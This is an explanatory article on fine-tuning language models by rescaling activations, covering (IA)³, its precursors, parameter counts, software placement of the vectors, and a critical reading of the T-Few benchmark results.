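# Fine-tuning by rescaling activations: (IA)³ and scale-and-shift methods

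## What does it mean to fine-tune a model by rescaling its activations?

Fine-tuning by rescaling activations adapts a trained neural network to a new task without changing its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the network learned in training and that ordinary fine-tuning changes. Rescaling methods instead learn a short list of multipliers for the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes from a particular input on the way to its output. There is one multiplier for each position in an activation vector, and it makes the value there larger or smaller.

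The best-known version for language models is (IA)³, short for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. The multipliers learned for one task took up 4.2 megabytes of disk space, while the eleven-billion-parameter model itself took up 41.5 gigabytes.

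### The transformer block

(IA)³ works on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented this architecture in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, 512 numbers long in the original base model. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. The basic block has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

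Attention moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, divides by the square root of the key length d_k, and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights adding up to one. The result is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

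Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The keys therefore help determine where information comes from, and the values determine what gets passed on. The original model ran eight of these operations in parallel, each with keys and values 64 numbers long.

The feed-forward network handles each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the original model, W₁ expands the 512 numbers to 2,048. The ReLU function, max(0, ·), then sets the negative values to zero, and W₂ reduces the result to 512 numbers. Each of the 2,048 hidden values is the output of one neuron. A neuron's incoming weights determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the layer's output. Later models often keep this layout but use a different nonlinearity.

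Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, so a running sum, called the residual stream, passes through the whole stack. Normalization layers control the size of the vectors by bringing each one to mean zero and standard deviation one. They then usually multiply each position in the vector by its own learned number and add another. So an ordinary transformer usually already contains some rescaling vectors, trained along with everything else.

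### Channels are not features

A channel is one coordinate of an activation vector, such as the output of a single feed-forward neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" (examples from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Features often share channels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes neurons that fire for several unrelated concepts as a recurring obstacle to interpreting networks. The usual explanation starts from the idea that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that direction need not lie along a coordinate axis.

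Suppose a layer has two channels and represents feature A by the direction (1, 1) and feature B by (1, −1). Both features use both channels, but the directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. If fine-tuning doubles the first channel, an input that contains only A produces (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). Since (2, 1) equals 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1), the rescaling has strengthened A by 50% and also added B at half strength, even though the input doesn't contain B.

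Networks may also represent more features than they have channels, which researchers call superposition. For example, a single channel can go up when one rare feature is present and down when another is. A later layer can then recover the first feature from the channel's positive values and the second from its negative values, with errors only when both features occur together. Shi and colleagues review this smallest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Multiplying such a channel by a positive number strengthens or weakens both features together.

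Elhage and collaborators demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues still list it among their field's core hypotheses in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Even without superposition, features need not line up with channels, as the two perpendicular features above show. The degree of misalignment probably varies from layer to layer, because a nonlinearity that acts on each channel separately, as in the feed-forward hidden layer, somewhat favors features that line up with single neurons.

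### Ways of fine-tuning

Pretraining fits a model to a large, general body of data, and fine-tuning trains it further for a narrower purpose. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory because training with Adam, a common optimizer, requires storing a gradient and two running statistics for each weight being trained. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) puts the total in practice at 12 to 20 times the memory of the weights. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new copy of the model for every task.

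Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of existing or new parameters. A popular method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, two thin matrices of width eight have 65,536 parameters in total. A vector that rescales the same matrix's output has 4,096, one per output channel. LoRA can give an output channel new incoming weights, within the limits of its low rank, whereas a rescaling vector can only strengthen, weaken or flip the sign of the channel's existing response.

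Few-shot fine-tuning is training on a few dozen labelled examples; Liu and colleagues used between 20 and 70 per dataset. Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, puts the examples in the model's input and changes no parameters. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can carry out new ones. An early example is T0, the model to which Liu and colleagues applied (IA)³. Its developers trained T5, a pretrained model, on many datasets rewritten as prompts. They held out some kinds of task, including sentence completion and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), to test whether the training generalised.

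### Multiplying by a learned vector

The operation itself is short:

y = l ⊙ x

Rescaling computes y = l ⊙ x, where x is an activation vector, l is the rescaling vector, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. For example, if four feed-forward neurons have outputs x = (2, 0, 5, 3) and the learned vector is l = (1.5, 4, 0, 1), the result is y = (3, 0, 0, 3). The first neuron's output grows by half, the third's becomes zero, and the fourth's is unchanged. The second neuron has the largest multiplier, but its output stays at zero because it was zero before rescaling. On another input, x = (0, 1, 2, 1), the same l gives (0, 4, 0, 1), and the second neuron has the largest output. Training usually starts with every entry of l at one, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before, and then adjusts the entries by gradient descent. (IA)³ applies such vectors to the keys, the values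 and the feed-forward activations of each block.

Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so rescaling a neuron's output cannot make it fire on an input where it was silent. This limit makes the method interesting for more than its efficiency. If a frozen network learns a new task through rescaling alone, that might suggest pretraining had already built the features the task needed, though it may not prove it. Fine-tuning in general could then be mostly gating, which means changing how strongly existing channels contribute without changing what they respond to.

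The example of the two perpendicular features is one reason to hesitate, since turning up a channel is not the same as turning up a feature. Depth is another reason, because rescaling channels in one layer can change which inputs make a neuron in the next layer fire. Suppose that neuron computes max(0, a − b) from two channels a and b, so it fires when a exceeds b. If the multiplier on b is set to zero, the neuron fires whenever a is positive, even though its weights haven't changed.

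### Where the idea came from

Fine-tuning by rescaling activations is older than large language models. In *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Speaker Adaptation*, Swietojanski and Renals (2014) adapted a speech recognition network to new speakers using a small amount of untranscribed audio. They scaled each hidden unit's output by an amplitude between 0 and 2, learned one set of amplitudes per speaker, and kept the rest of the network fixed. The network had six layers of 2,048 units, so each speaker required 12,288 amplitudes, compared with 46 million weights in the network. Because the audio had no transcripts, they used the network's own first transcription as the training target. On one test set of TED talks, the word error rate fell from 18.6 to 16.2 percent, and across three test sets the relative reduction was about 8 to 15 percent.

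Swietojanski and Renals also ran the adaptation with the correct transcripts as targets, only to test how much adjusting the amplitudes could help, and the error rate fell by 24.7 percent. They pointed out that this happened without refining the model's knowledge of speech, because the learned feature detectors stayed fixed. That interpretation is plausible for speaker adaptation, since a new speaker uses the same speech sounds as the speakers in the training data, and the existing detectors could be expected to remain useful. There is no such assurance that they would be useful for a new task.

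A follow-up paper shows that rescaling depends on what the units learned in earlier training. Swietojanski, Li and Renals (2016), in *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Acoustic Model Adaptation*, trained a toy network of four hidden units on data drawn from two conflicting functions. The units fitted the average, and no reweighting of them closely approximated the function the researchers then tried to recover. Learning amplitudes during the original training, with a separate set for each function, produced units that could fit either one. This also helped with real speech, lowering the error rate after adaptation from 19.1 to 18.0 percent on a harder set of TED talks. So rescaling can fail when a network lacks suitable units. The toy network had only one hidden layer, though, so its amplitudes could only reweight fixed functions, whereas amplitudes in deeper networks can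 do more.

In *FiLM* (feature-wise linear modulation), Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) built a system to answer questions about pictures of simple objects. A language network read each question and computed from it a scale and a shift for each channel of an image network, so the vectors changed with every question. The system answered 97.7 percent of the questions in the CLEVR benchmark correctly, compared with 92.6 percent for people. The scales mattered far more than the shifts. Replacing the scales at test time with their average over the training set lowered accuracy by 65.4 points, while doing the same to the shifts lowered it by one point. The scales also did more than gate channels. Many were near zero and shut their channels off, but 36 percent were negative, and because a ReLU followed, a negative scale could let through activations that a positive one would have blocked.

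FiLM's main result provides little evidence about whether pretrained features suffice, because the image network's modulated layers trained together with the scales and shifts and could develop features suited to them. In a more direct test, Perez and colleagues froze the image side and retrained only the language side on 18,000 questions written by people, which included new words and concepts. Accuracy on such questions rose from 56.6 to 75.9 percent. Some of that gain must come from learning the new words, so it is hard to tell how much came from using old visual features in new ways.

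Fixed vectors for whole new tasks arrived with Mudrarkarta, Sandler and colleagues (2018) and *K for the Price of 1*. They took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and for each new task retrained the scales and biases of the normalization layers, with or without the final classifying layer. With the network InceptionV3 they obtained these accuracies, in percent:

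| What they trained | Parameters trained | Flowers | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 205,000–402,000 | 84.5 | 55 | 45.9 |
| Scales and biases, with a random last layer | 36,000 | 79.5 | 33 | 52.3 |
| Scales and biases plus last layer | 241,000–437,000 | 90.4 | 81 | 70.7 |
| Everything | 25 million | 93.3 | 92.3 | 87.3 |

Training about 36,000 scales and biases along with the last layer raised accuracy on cars by 26 points over training the last layer alone. Accuracy was still 11 points lower than with full fine-tuning on cars, and nearly 17 points lower on aircraft.

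Mudrarkarta and colleagues explained the gains with the intuition that channels together form a space, rather than individually corresponding to high-level features, so even simple changes to that space can alter the classification a great deal. Scales and biases inside the network can separate two kinds of input that the layers below the last would otherwise map to the same point, which the last layer cannot do. They also trained scales and biases, together with the last layer, in a network whose other weights were random and which therefore had no pretrained features. This reached 20 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0 percent for training only the last layer and 71.8 percent for training everything. Twenty percent is low, but it is high enough that the success of tuning scales and biases does not by itself show that the useful features were already there.

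(IA)³ belongs with the speaker amplitudes and the retrained normalization layers because it learns one fixed set of vectors per task, which doesn't depend on the input. Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2022) made the same choice for image models in *Scaling & Shifting Your Features*, partly because fixed vectors can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrix after training, so the adapted network takes no more compute to run than the original. FiLM's vectors can't be merged this way because they are computed anew for each question.

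## How does (IA)³ change a transformer, and what can it not change?

(IA)³ adds rescaling vectors to every block of a transformer: l_k for the keys, l_v for the values and l_ff for the hidden activations of the feed-forward network. Attention becomes

softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ) / √d_k) (l_v ⊙ V)

and the feed-forward network becomes

(l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x)) W₂

where γ is the nonlinearity. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that they didn't need a vector for every set of activations and that these places were enough. Each block has its own vectors, but within a block the same vector applies to every token, so the entry for channel j multiplies channel j at each position in the text. All entries start at one.

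Liu and colleagues use T0, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. Each decoder block contains a second attention operation, which takes its keys and values from the encoder's output and has its own l_k and l_v. An encoder block therefore has three vectors and a decoder block has five. Everything else stays frozen, including the word embeddings and the matrices that produce the queries.

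### Counting the parameters

The smaller version of T0, with three billion parameters, has 24 encoder blocks and 24 decoder blocks. Its keys and values are 2,048 numbers long, counting all attention heads together, and its feed-forward hidden layer has 5,120 channels. That gives:

- encoder: 24 × (2,048 + 2,048 + 5,120) = 24 × 9,216 = 221,184
- decoder: 24 × (4 × 2,048 + 5,120) = 24 × 13,312 = 319,488
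- total: 540,672

This matches the 540,000 parameters that Liu and colleagues report, about 0.018 percent of the model. The LoRA updates in the same comparison had 9.1 million parameters, about 17 times as many.

The number of parameters (IA)³ adds depends more on a network's shape than on its size. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the dimension of T0 3B = 2048*, cookiemonster asked why T0 is twice as wide as the original T5 of the same size, and was told that T0 descends from a revised T5, version 1.1. According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, the original T5 has longer keys and values (4,096) and a much wider hidden layer (16,384) than T0. (IA)³ would therefore need 1,376,256 parameters for the original T5, two and a half times as many as for T0, although the two models are about the same size.

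### Merging the vectors, or keeping them apart

Every multiplication in (IA)³ sits next to a matrix multiplication, and the two can be combined:

l ⊙ Wx = (l ⊙ W)x

On the right, each entry of l multiplies a whole row of W. For example, a row (1, 2) turns the input (3, 1) into 5. A multiplier of 2 raises that to 10, and so does replacing the row with (2, 4). The key matrix can absorb l_k in this way, and the value matrix can absorb l_v. A nonlinearity separates l_ff from W₁, so W₂ absorbs l_ff instead, with each entry multiplying one neuron's outgoing weights. If a layer adds a bias before the rescaling, the bias needs the same multiplier. T5's linear layers have no biases (*Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)*, 2024), so this doesn't arise there.

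After the (IA)³ vectors are merged into its weights, the model needs no more computation than the original, but it serves only one task. Merging may also be unavailable if the model is stored at reduced precision. MindNLP's *IA3*, a port of the Hugging Face code, raises an error if someone tries to merge the vectors into a model loaded in 8-bit or 4-bit form.

Leaving the vectors unmerged lets one copy of the model serve many tasks at once. A batch might contain a film review to classify, a pair of sentences to compare and a story to complete. The model multiplies all three by the same frozen matrix W in one operation, then multiplies each result by the vector for its task. Liu and colleagues wanted this because in-context learning already allows it, with each example carrying its own prompt. Fine-tuning methods that rewrite the weights make mixed batches inefficient or awkward, since each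 example would in effect need a different model. LoRA can also keep its update separate, but then each adapted matrix requires two extra multiplications by thin matrices instead of one multiplication per channel.

Lialin and colleagues list "gating" as an inference overhead of (IA)³, which is true when the vectors are not merged into the weights. Liu and colleagues write that there is no overhead, which is true once they are merged. Even unmerged, the vectors add little computation. An encoder block of the three-billion-parameter T0 has about 48 million weights in its matrices, so the vectors add roughly one multiplication per token for every 5,200 the block already performs.

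### What each vector reweights

Attention scores a query q against a key k by their dot product, and l_k puts a weight on each term of that sum:

q · (l_k ⊙ k) = Σⱼ lⱼ qⱼ kⱼ = (l_k ⊙ q) · k

The last expression shows that scaling the keys has the same effect as scaling the queries. A second vector for the queries would add nothing, because only the product of the two multipliers would affect the score.

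Changing these weights can shift most of the attention from one token to another. Suppose a query is (1, 2) and two tokens have keys (3, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out the division by √d_k, the scores are 3 and 2, and softmax gives the first token 73 percent of the attention. With l_k = (0.5, 2), the scores become 1.5 and 4, and the first token gets 8 percent. But l_k can't make the model compare tokens in an entirely new way. The third query channel is always multiplied by the third key channel, never the fourth, and the projections that compute those channels from a token's vector stay the same. T5 also adds a bias to every score that depends on the relative positions of the two tokens. Since l_k doesn't change this bias, it can shift the balance between content and position. If l_k were zero throughout a head, position alone would determine where that head attends.

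The value vector l_v is the same for every token, so it can move outside the weighted sum:

Σᵢ aᵢ (l_v ⊙ vᵢ) = l_v ⊙ Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention paid to token i. The next matrix turns each value channel into a fixed direction in the residual stream, and l_v sets how far the channel pushes in that direction. The feed-forward vector works similarly. If hⱼ is the output of neuron j and wⱼ its outgoing weights, the layer now adds

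Σⱼ lⱼ hⱼ wⱼ

to the residual stream. Each neuron still writes along the same line as before, only more strongly, more weakly or in reverse.

### A full-rank update that turns nothing

Merging l into W changes the matrix by

ΔW = diag(l − 1) W

where diag(l − 1) is the matrix with the entries of l − 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If no entry of l equals one and W has full rank, ΔW has full rank too. The rank of LoRA's update can't exceed the width of its two thin matrices, which is often 4 or 8. By this measure rescaling makes the larger change with far fewer parameters, which sounds too good, and is. Rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix acts. It doesn't measure how freely training can choose the matrix.

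If W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and l = (2, 0.5), rescaling gives the rows (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5). The change has the rows (1, 2) and (−1.5, −0.5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the change has rank two, and LoRA with width one couldn't produce it. But LoRA with width one could replace the first row of W with (2, 1) and leave the second alone, since adding (1, −1) to a single row is a change of rank one. No choice of l can do this, because rescaling only multiplies the row (1, 2) by a number, and (2, 1) isn't a multiple of (1, 2).

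(IA)³ preserves even more in the feed-forward network. It leaves a neuron's incoming weights unchanged and only rescales its outgoing weights, which keep their direction unless the sign flips. Within a single layer, (IA)³ is therefore a fairly pure case of gating.

### What the first training step measures

Write x_tj for the activation of channel j at position t and y_tj = lⱼ x_tj for its rescaled value. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the multiplier is

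∂L/∂lⱼ = Σₜ x_tj · ∂L/∂y_tj

At the start of training every multiplier is one and y equals x, so the gradient is each activation times its own gradient, summed over the positions in the text. (For a batch, the sum also runs over the examples.)

Researchers who prune networks use the same quantity to estimate which channels matter. Deleting a channel means moving its multiplier from one to zero, which to a first approximation changes the loss by −∂L/∂lⱼ. The first step of plain gradient descent therefore raises the multipliers of channels whose removal would, by this estimate, increase the loss on the new task, and lowers those of channels whose removal would reduce it. The estimate is local, so it can be badly wrong for a change as large as deletion, particularly when channels have overlapping functions. Liu and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, so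 their first step would not have been proportional to these estimates.

Suppose a neuron has activations 2, 0 and 5 at three positions, and the loss has gradients 0.1, −3 and −0.2 with respect to them. The gradient for the multiplier is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, so raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.1 should lower the loss by about 0.08. The loss would fall fastest if the neuron fired at the second position, but that position adds nothing to the multiplier's gradient because the activation there is 0. A multiplier on the neuron's output can't make it fire there, since any multiple of 0 is 0. Training the neuron's incoming weights or bias could, but the updates would have to come from other positions, because a ReLU that outputs 0 passes no gradient back to them.

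Training few parameters doesn't proportionally reduce the computation needed for gradients, because the gradient for a vector in the first block has to pass back through every frozen block above it. Lialin and colleagues therefore credit (IA)³ with saving storage and memory over full fine-tuning, but not with reducing the computation for backpropagation.

### Two neurons and an immovable kink

The limits are easiest to see in a network with one input and two hidden neurons, relu(x) and relu(−x), where relu(x) means max(0, x). The first neuron fires when x is positive and the second when x is negative. With a rescaling vector on the hidden layer and outgoing weights of one, the network computes

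f(x) = l₁ · relu(x) + l₂ · relu(−x)

Different choices of l give quite different functions:

| l₁ | l₂ | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | \|x\| |
| 1 | −1 | x |
| 1 | 0 | relu(x) |
| 0 | 1 | relu(−x) |

So two multipliers can turn a function that ignores the sign of its input into one that returns its input unchanged, or one that discards half of all inputs. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs might well conclude that the network learned something new.

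Yet every function in this family consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0, with slope l₁ on the right and −l₂ on the left. The position of this kink depends on the neurons' incoming weights and biases, which are frozen. If the new task requires relu(x − 1), which stays at zero until x = 1 and then rises, no choice of l produces it. On inputs between 0 and 2, the best fit in squared error is the line 0.3125x, which gives 0.31 at x = 1, where the correct value is 0, and 0.63 at x = 2, where the correct value is 1. More training data wouldn't help. The model would need either a neuron from pretraining with its kink at 1 or a later layer that builds one. For example, a following neuron relu(z − 1) that receives z = l₁ · relu(x) has its kink at x = 1/l₁, so changing l₁ moves the kink.

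### Gates, shared heads and rotated keys

Most current language models have only a decoder, and their blocks differ from those of the original 2017 transformer in ways that affect where the (IA)³ vectors go and what they do.

The feed-forward network now usually has a gate. It computes two hidden vectors from the same input, passes one through the nonlinearity and multiplies them channel by channel:

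(γ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), a version of T5 with such a gate reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.633 on held-out text, compared with 1.677 for the ReLU version. The gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so its hidden width was cut from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal, which also makes l_ff a third shorter. T0 already had gated layers, because T5 version 1.1 uses them, according to the documentation of T5X, Google's training code for these models. But Liu and colleagues' equation describes the simpler layer without a gate.

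The gate makes little difference to (IA)³ as long as the vector comes after the nonlinearity. Channel-by-channel multiplication can happen in any order, so scaling the output of W_up has the same effect as scaling the product that enters W_down, and the vector can merge into either matrix. It matters more that current models tend to use smooth nonlinearities that don't drop to exactly zero. GELU, a common choice, returns about −0.16 for an input of −1 and −0.004 for −3. Rescaling can't activate a ReLU neuron whose output is zero, but with GELU a large multiplier could in principle make such a small output large enough to matter. It would also amplify the neuron's ordinary outputs by the same factor, which limits how useful this could be.

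In many decoders, several query heads also share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers long. Its l_k and l_v therefore have 1,024 entries each, while l_ff has 14,336. Over 32 blocks, (IA)³ adds 524,288 parameters, slightly fewer than it adds to the T0 model with less than half as many weights. The feed-forward layers contain 87.5 percent of these parameters, compared with 45 percent in T0. Sharing also means that rescaling the keys is no longer equivalent to rescaling the queries, because one multiplier on a shared key channel affects all four query heads that use it, whereas multipliers on the queries could differ between those heads.

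Rotary position encoding breaks the equivalence in another way. It groups the channels of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, rather than adding a position bias to the scores. Scaling applied right after the key matrix happens before the rotation, and the order matters. Take a pair of key channels (1, 0), a relative rotation of 90 degrees that turns it into (0, 1), and a query (0, 1). Scaling the key by (2, 1) before the rotation gives (2, 0), which rotates to (0, 2), so the score is 2. Scaling the query by (2, 1) instead leaves it at (0, 1), so the score is 1. The results agree in general only if both channels of a pair have the same multiplier. The vector can still be merged into the key matrix because it directly follows that matrix, but a vector applied after the rotation generally couldn't be. Some models, such as Qwen3,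 also normalize each head's keys between the key matrix and the rotation. This cancels any common factor in the head's part of l_k, so the vector can change the balance among channels but can't sharpen or flatten the head's attention by making all its keys longer or shorter.

### Where the software puts the vectors

Many people use (IA)³ through PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Its documentation page, *IA3*, describes vectors that rescale the outputs of the key and value layers and the input of the second feed-forward layer. For a typical decoder, users list k_proj, v_proj and down_proj as target modules, then list down_proj again as a feed-forward module. The second listing makes the library scale the layer's input. Without it, the library would apply a different method, scaling the layer's output with one number per channel of the residual stream instead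 of one per neuron.

The T5 example on the same page lists the layers k, v and w0, with a zero. The last layer's real name is wo, with the letter o, according to a copy of the library's default settings on Hugging Face. PEFT reports an error only if nothing on the list matches, according to a user's notes on Gemma 4, also on Hugging Face. Anyone who copies the example would therefore probably train the vectors for the keys and values but not the feed-forward ones, and get no warning. The notes describe a similar problem in Gemma 4, where 5 of one model's 30 layers have no separate value layer for v_proj to match.

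The copied defaults also depart from the published equations for several models. For Llama and Mistral, they scale keys and values, as Liu and colleagues did. For Gemma and Qwen2, they scale queries instead of keys, which is not equivalent in models with rotary encoding. For Meta's older OPT model, they scale both queries and keys, which is redundant, and don't scale values. For GPT-2, which computes queries, keys and values in one combined layer, they scale all three.

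AI2 Tango, a library from the Allen Institute for AI, adapts Liu and colleagues' own code. It splits GPT-2's combined layer and scales only the keys and values, which is closer to the original. In the feed-forward network, however, it scales the output of the first layer before the nonlinearity:

γ(l_ff ⊙ (W₁x + b₁))

For ReLU and positive multipliers, the order makes no difference, because doubling a number before or after removing negative values gives the same result. With GELU the results differ. For an input of −0.5, doubling first gives −0.16 and doubling afterwards gives −0.31. A negative multiplier placed before a ReLU makes the neuron active on the inputs where it used to output zero, as some of the negative scales in FiLM could. The kink stays where it was, since the multiplier also scales the bias. An experiment that used this placement and found negative entries would therefore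 not be evidence of pure gating.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, raise a more practical problem. According to Hugging Face's *Helper methods*, several of them, including Llama 4 and Qwen3's mixture-of-experts version, store all their experts' weights in shared three-dimensional arrays instead of separate layers. PEFT can apply LoRA to these arrays through a setting called target_parameters, but it documents no such setting for (IA)³. Each expert could mathematically have its own l_ff, but someone would probably have to write the code for it.

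## Why did (IA)³ beat full fine-tuning and prompting with few examples?

Liu and colleagues introduced (IA)³ as part of T-Few, a recipe designed to be applied to any new task without adjustment. Someone with only a few dozen labelled examples can hardly spare any for comparing settings, so the recipe fixes the model, the losses and the training schedule in advance. In their 2022 experiments, (IA)³ scored higher than full fine-tuning, but only by about one point. T-Few also scored higher than GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model from 2020 that was given examples in its prompt, but nearly all of that lead came from one kind of task.

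### The model and the tests

T-Few starts from T0, which did best of the several pretrained models Liu and colleagues tried. T0 is a T5 model that first learned to fill gaps in a large body of text, then to continue text, and finally to perform prompted tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases.

The tests came from the kinds of task that T0's developers had held out:

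- sentence completion (COPA, HellaSwag and Story Cloze)
- natural language inference (RTE, CB and ANLI)
- working out what a pronoun or a blank refers to (WSC and Winogrande)
- deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC)

ANLI has three rounds with separate scores, so each average covers eleven scores. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues drew five training sets of the same size that GPT-3's developers had used, between 20 and 70 examples. They report the median accuracy across these sets and all available prompt wordings, with the interquartile range as a measure of spread.

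All of these datasets offer a fixed set of answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. It computes a probability for each option, and the highest-scoring option counts as its answer. Liu and colleagues call this rank classification.

### Training for a ranking

Language models normally train on a loss that depends only on the correct answer y, which has T tokens y₁ to y_T, given the input x:

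L_LM = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

A ranking also depends on the wrong answers. T-Few therefore adds an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the model gives the tokens of wrong answers lower probabilities:

L_UL = −[Σₙ Σₜ log(1 − p(ŷₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | x, ŷ₍<t₎⁽ⁿ⁾))] / Σₙ T⁽ⁿ⁾

Here ŷ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th wrong answer and T⁽ⁿ⁾ is its length.

Another problem is that long answers tend to have low probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. T-Few corrects for this by ranking answers by their average log-probability per token, β(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎). A third loss trains the model on the same quantity:

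L_LN = −log [exp β(x, y) / (exp β(x, y) + Σₙ exp β(x, ŷ⁽ⁿ⁾))]

Suppose the correct answer has four tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the only wrong answer is a single token with probability 0.1. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.0625, so the wrong answer ranks higher without length normalization. With normalization, the correct answer ranks higher because its probability per token is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the wrong answer. The three losses are 0.69, 0.11 and −log(0.5/0.6) = 0.18. T-Few adds them without weights, for a total of 0.98, because weights would be more settings to tune.

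When Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter T0 with the ordinary loss, average accuracy was 60.7 percent. Adding the unlikelihood loss raised it to 62.7 percent, adding the length-normalised loss instead raised it to 63.25, and adding both raised it to 63.3. (Their text attributes the 62.7 to the length-normalised loss, but their tables of individual datasets show that it belongs to the unlikelihood loss.) The unlikelihood loss therefore contributed almost nothing to full fine-tuning when the length-normalised loss was already used.

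The last part of T-Few is pre-training the (IA)³ vectors on the same mixture of tasks that produced T0, for 100,000 steps of 16 examples. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 64.6 to 65.8 percent. Fine-tuning on the new task then takes 1,000 steps of eight examples at a learning rate of 0.003. With 41 training examples, the median in these tests, each example is used about 195 times, with a randomly chosen prompt wording each time.

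### A lead of about one point

Before adding pre-training, Liu and colleagues compared (IA)³ with full fine-tuning and a range of parameter-efficient methods on the smaller T0. With all three losses, (IA)³ reached 64.6 percent and full fine-tuning reached 63.3 percent. The table shows more methods, trained with only the ordinary and length-normalised losses. Adapters are small networks inserted between the layers, and Compacter is a version with fewer parameters. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning train extra vectors that the model processes along with the input.

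| Method | Parameters trained | Accuracy (%) | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ | 540,000 | 64.05 | see below | see below |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 billion | 63.25 | 300 | 0.0003 |
| LoRA | 9.1 million | 62.57 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Compacter | 807,000 | 61.27 | 500 | 0.003 |
| Adapters | 12.9 million | 60.71 | 500 | 0.003 |
| Prefix tuning | 576,000 | 58.71 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Normalization layers only | 250,000 | 57.07 | 300 | 0.0003 |
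| Prompt tuning, 10 vectors | 41,000 | 52.12 | 1,000 | 0.3 |

(IA)³'s lead of 0.8 or 1.3 points is small compared with the spread in scores on individual datasets. Full fine-tuning with all three losses had an interquartile range of 11 points on COPA, 8.8 on HellaSwag and 7.7 on WSC. (IA)³ varied less on all three datasets, but its range on WSC was still 6.7 points. (IA)³ was ahead on seven of the eleven scores, behind on three and level on one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the ten untied scores would occur by chance about one time in three. (IA)³ led by six points on COPA, which alone accounts for about 40 percent of the average lead, and COPA has only 100 test questions.

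Liu and colleagues ran the comparison with all four combinations of the extra losses, and (IA)³ beat full fine-tuning every time, by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The four comparisons use the same datasets, so they are far from independent, but they make a lucky choice of loss an unlikely explanation for this result. The claim that (IA)³ was the only efficient method to beat full fine-tuning is weaker, because LoRA also did so by about 0.3 points, both with the ordinary loss alone and with just the unlikelihood loss added.

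The safest conclusion is that (IA)³ matched full fine-tuning and may have done slightly better, even though it trained only 0.018 percent as many parameters.

The normalization layers also contain rescaling vectors, yet training them alone gave an accuracy seven points below (IA)³. The smaller T0 has 122 of these layers with 2,048 scales each, which gives the 250,000 parameters in the table. The position of the scales may be one reason for the lower accuracy. They act on what enters each part of a block, so one scale affects queries, keys and values together, and none controls an individual feed-forward neuron.

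But (IA)³ and the normalization layers were also trained differently. Liu and colleagues' appendix has no separate entry for (IA)³, which probably used the recipe's 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. The normalization layers ran for 300 steps at a tenth of that rate. For both, the learning rate rises briefly and then falls steadily to zero, so the rates of all the steps add up to about 1.5 for (IA)³ and 0.045 for the normalization layers. This sum is a rough guide to how far a typical parameter can move, because the optimizer, Adafactor, evens out differences in gradient size. An (IA)³ multiplier could easily go from 1 to 2, while a normalization scale could hardly change by more than 0.05. The normalization layers may have had too little training, so the seven-point gap isn't good evidence that they are the wrong place to rescale.

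Full fine-tuning used the same short schedule. Its learning rate is usually low because billions of weights change together. The appendix gives only one setting for full fine-tuning, and a better one might have closed the one-point gap.

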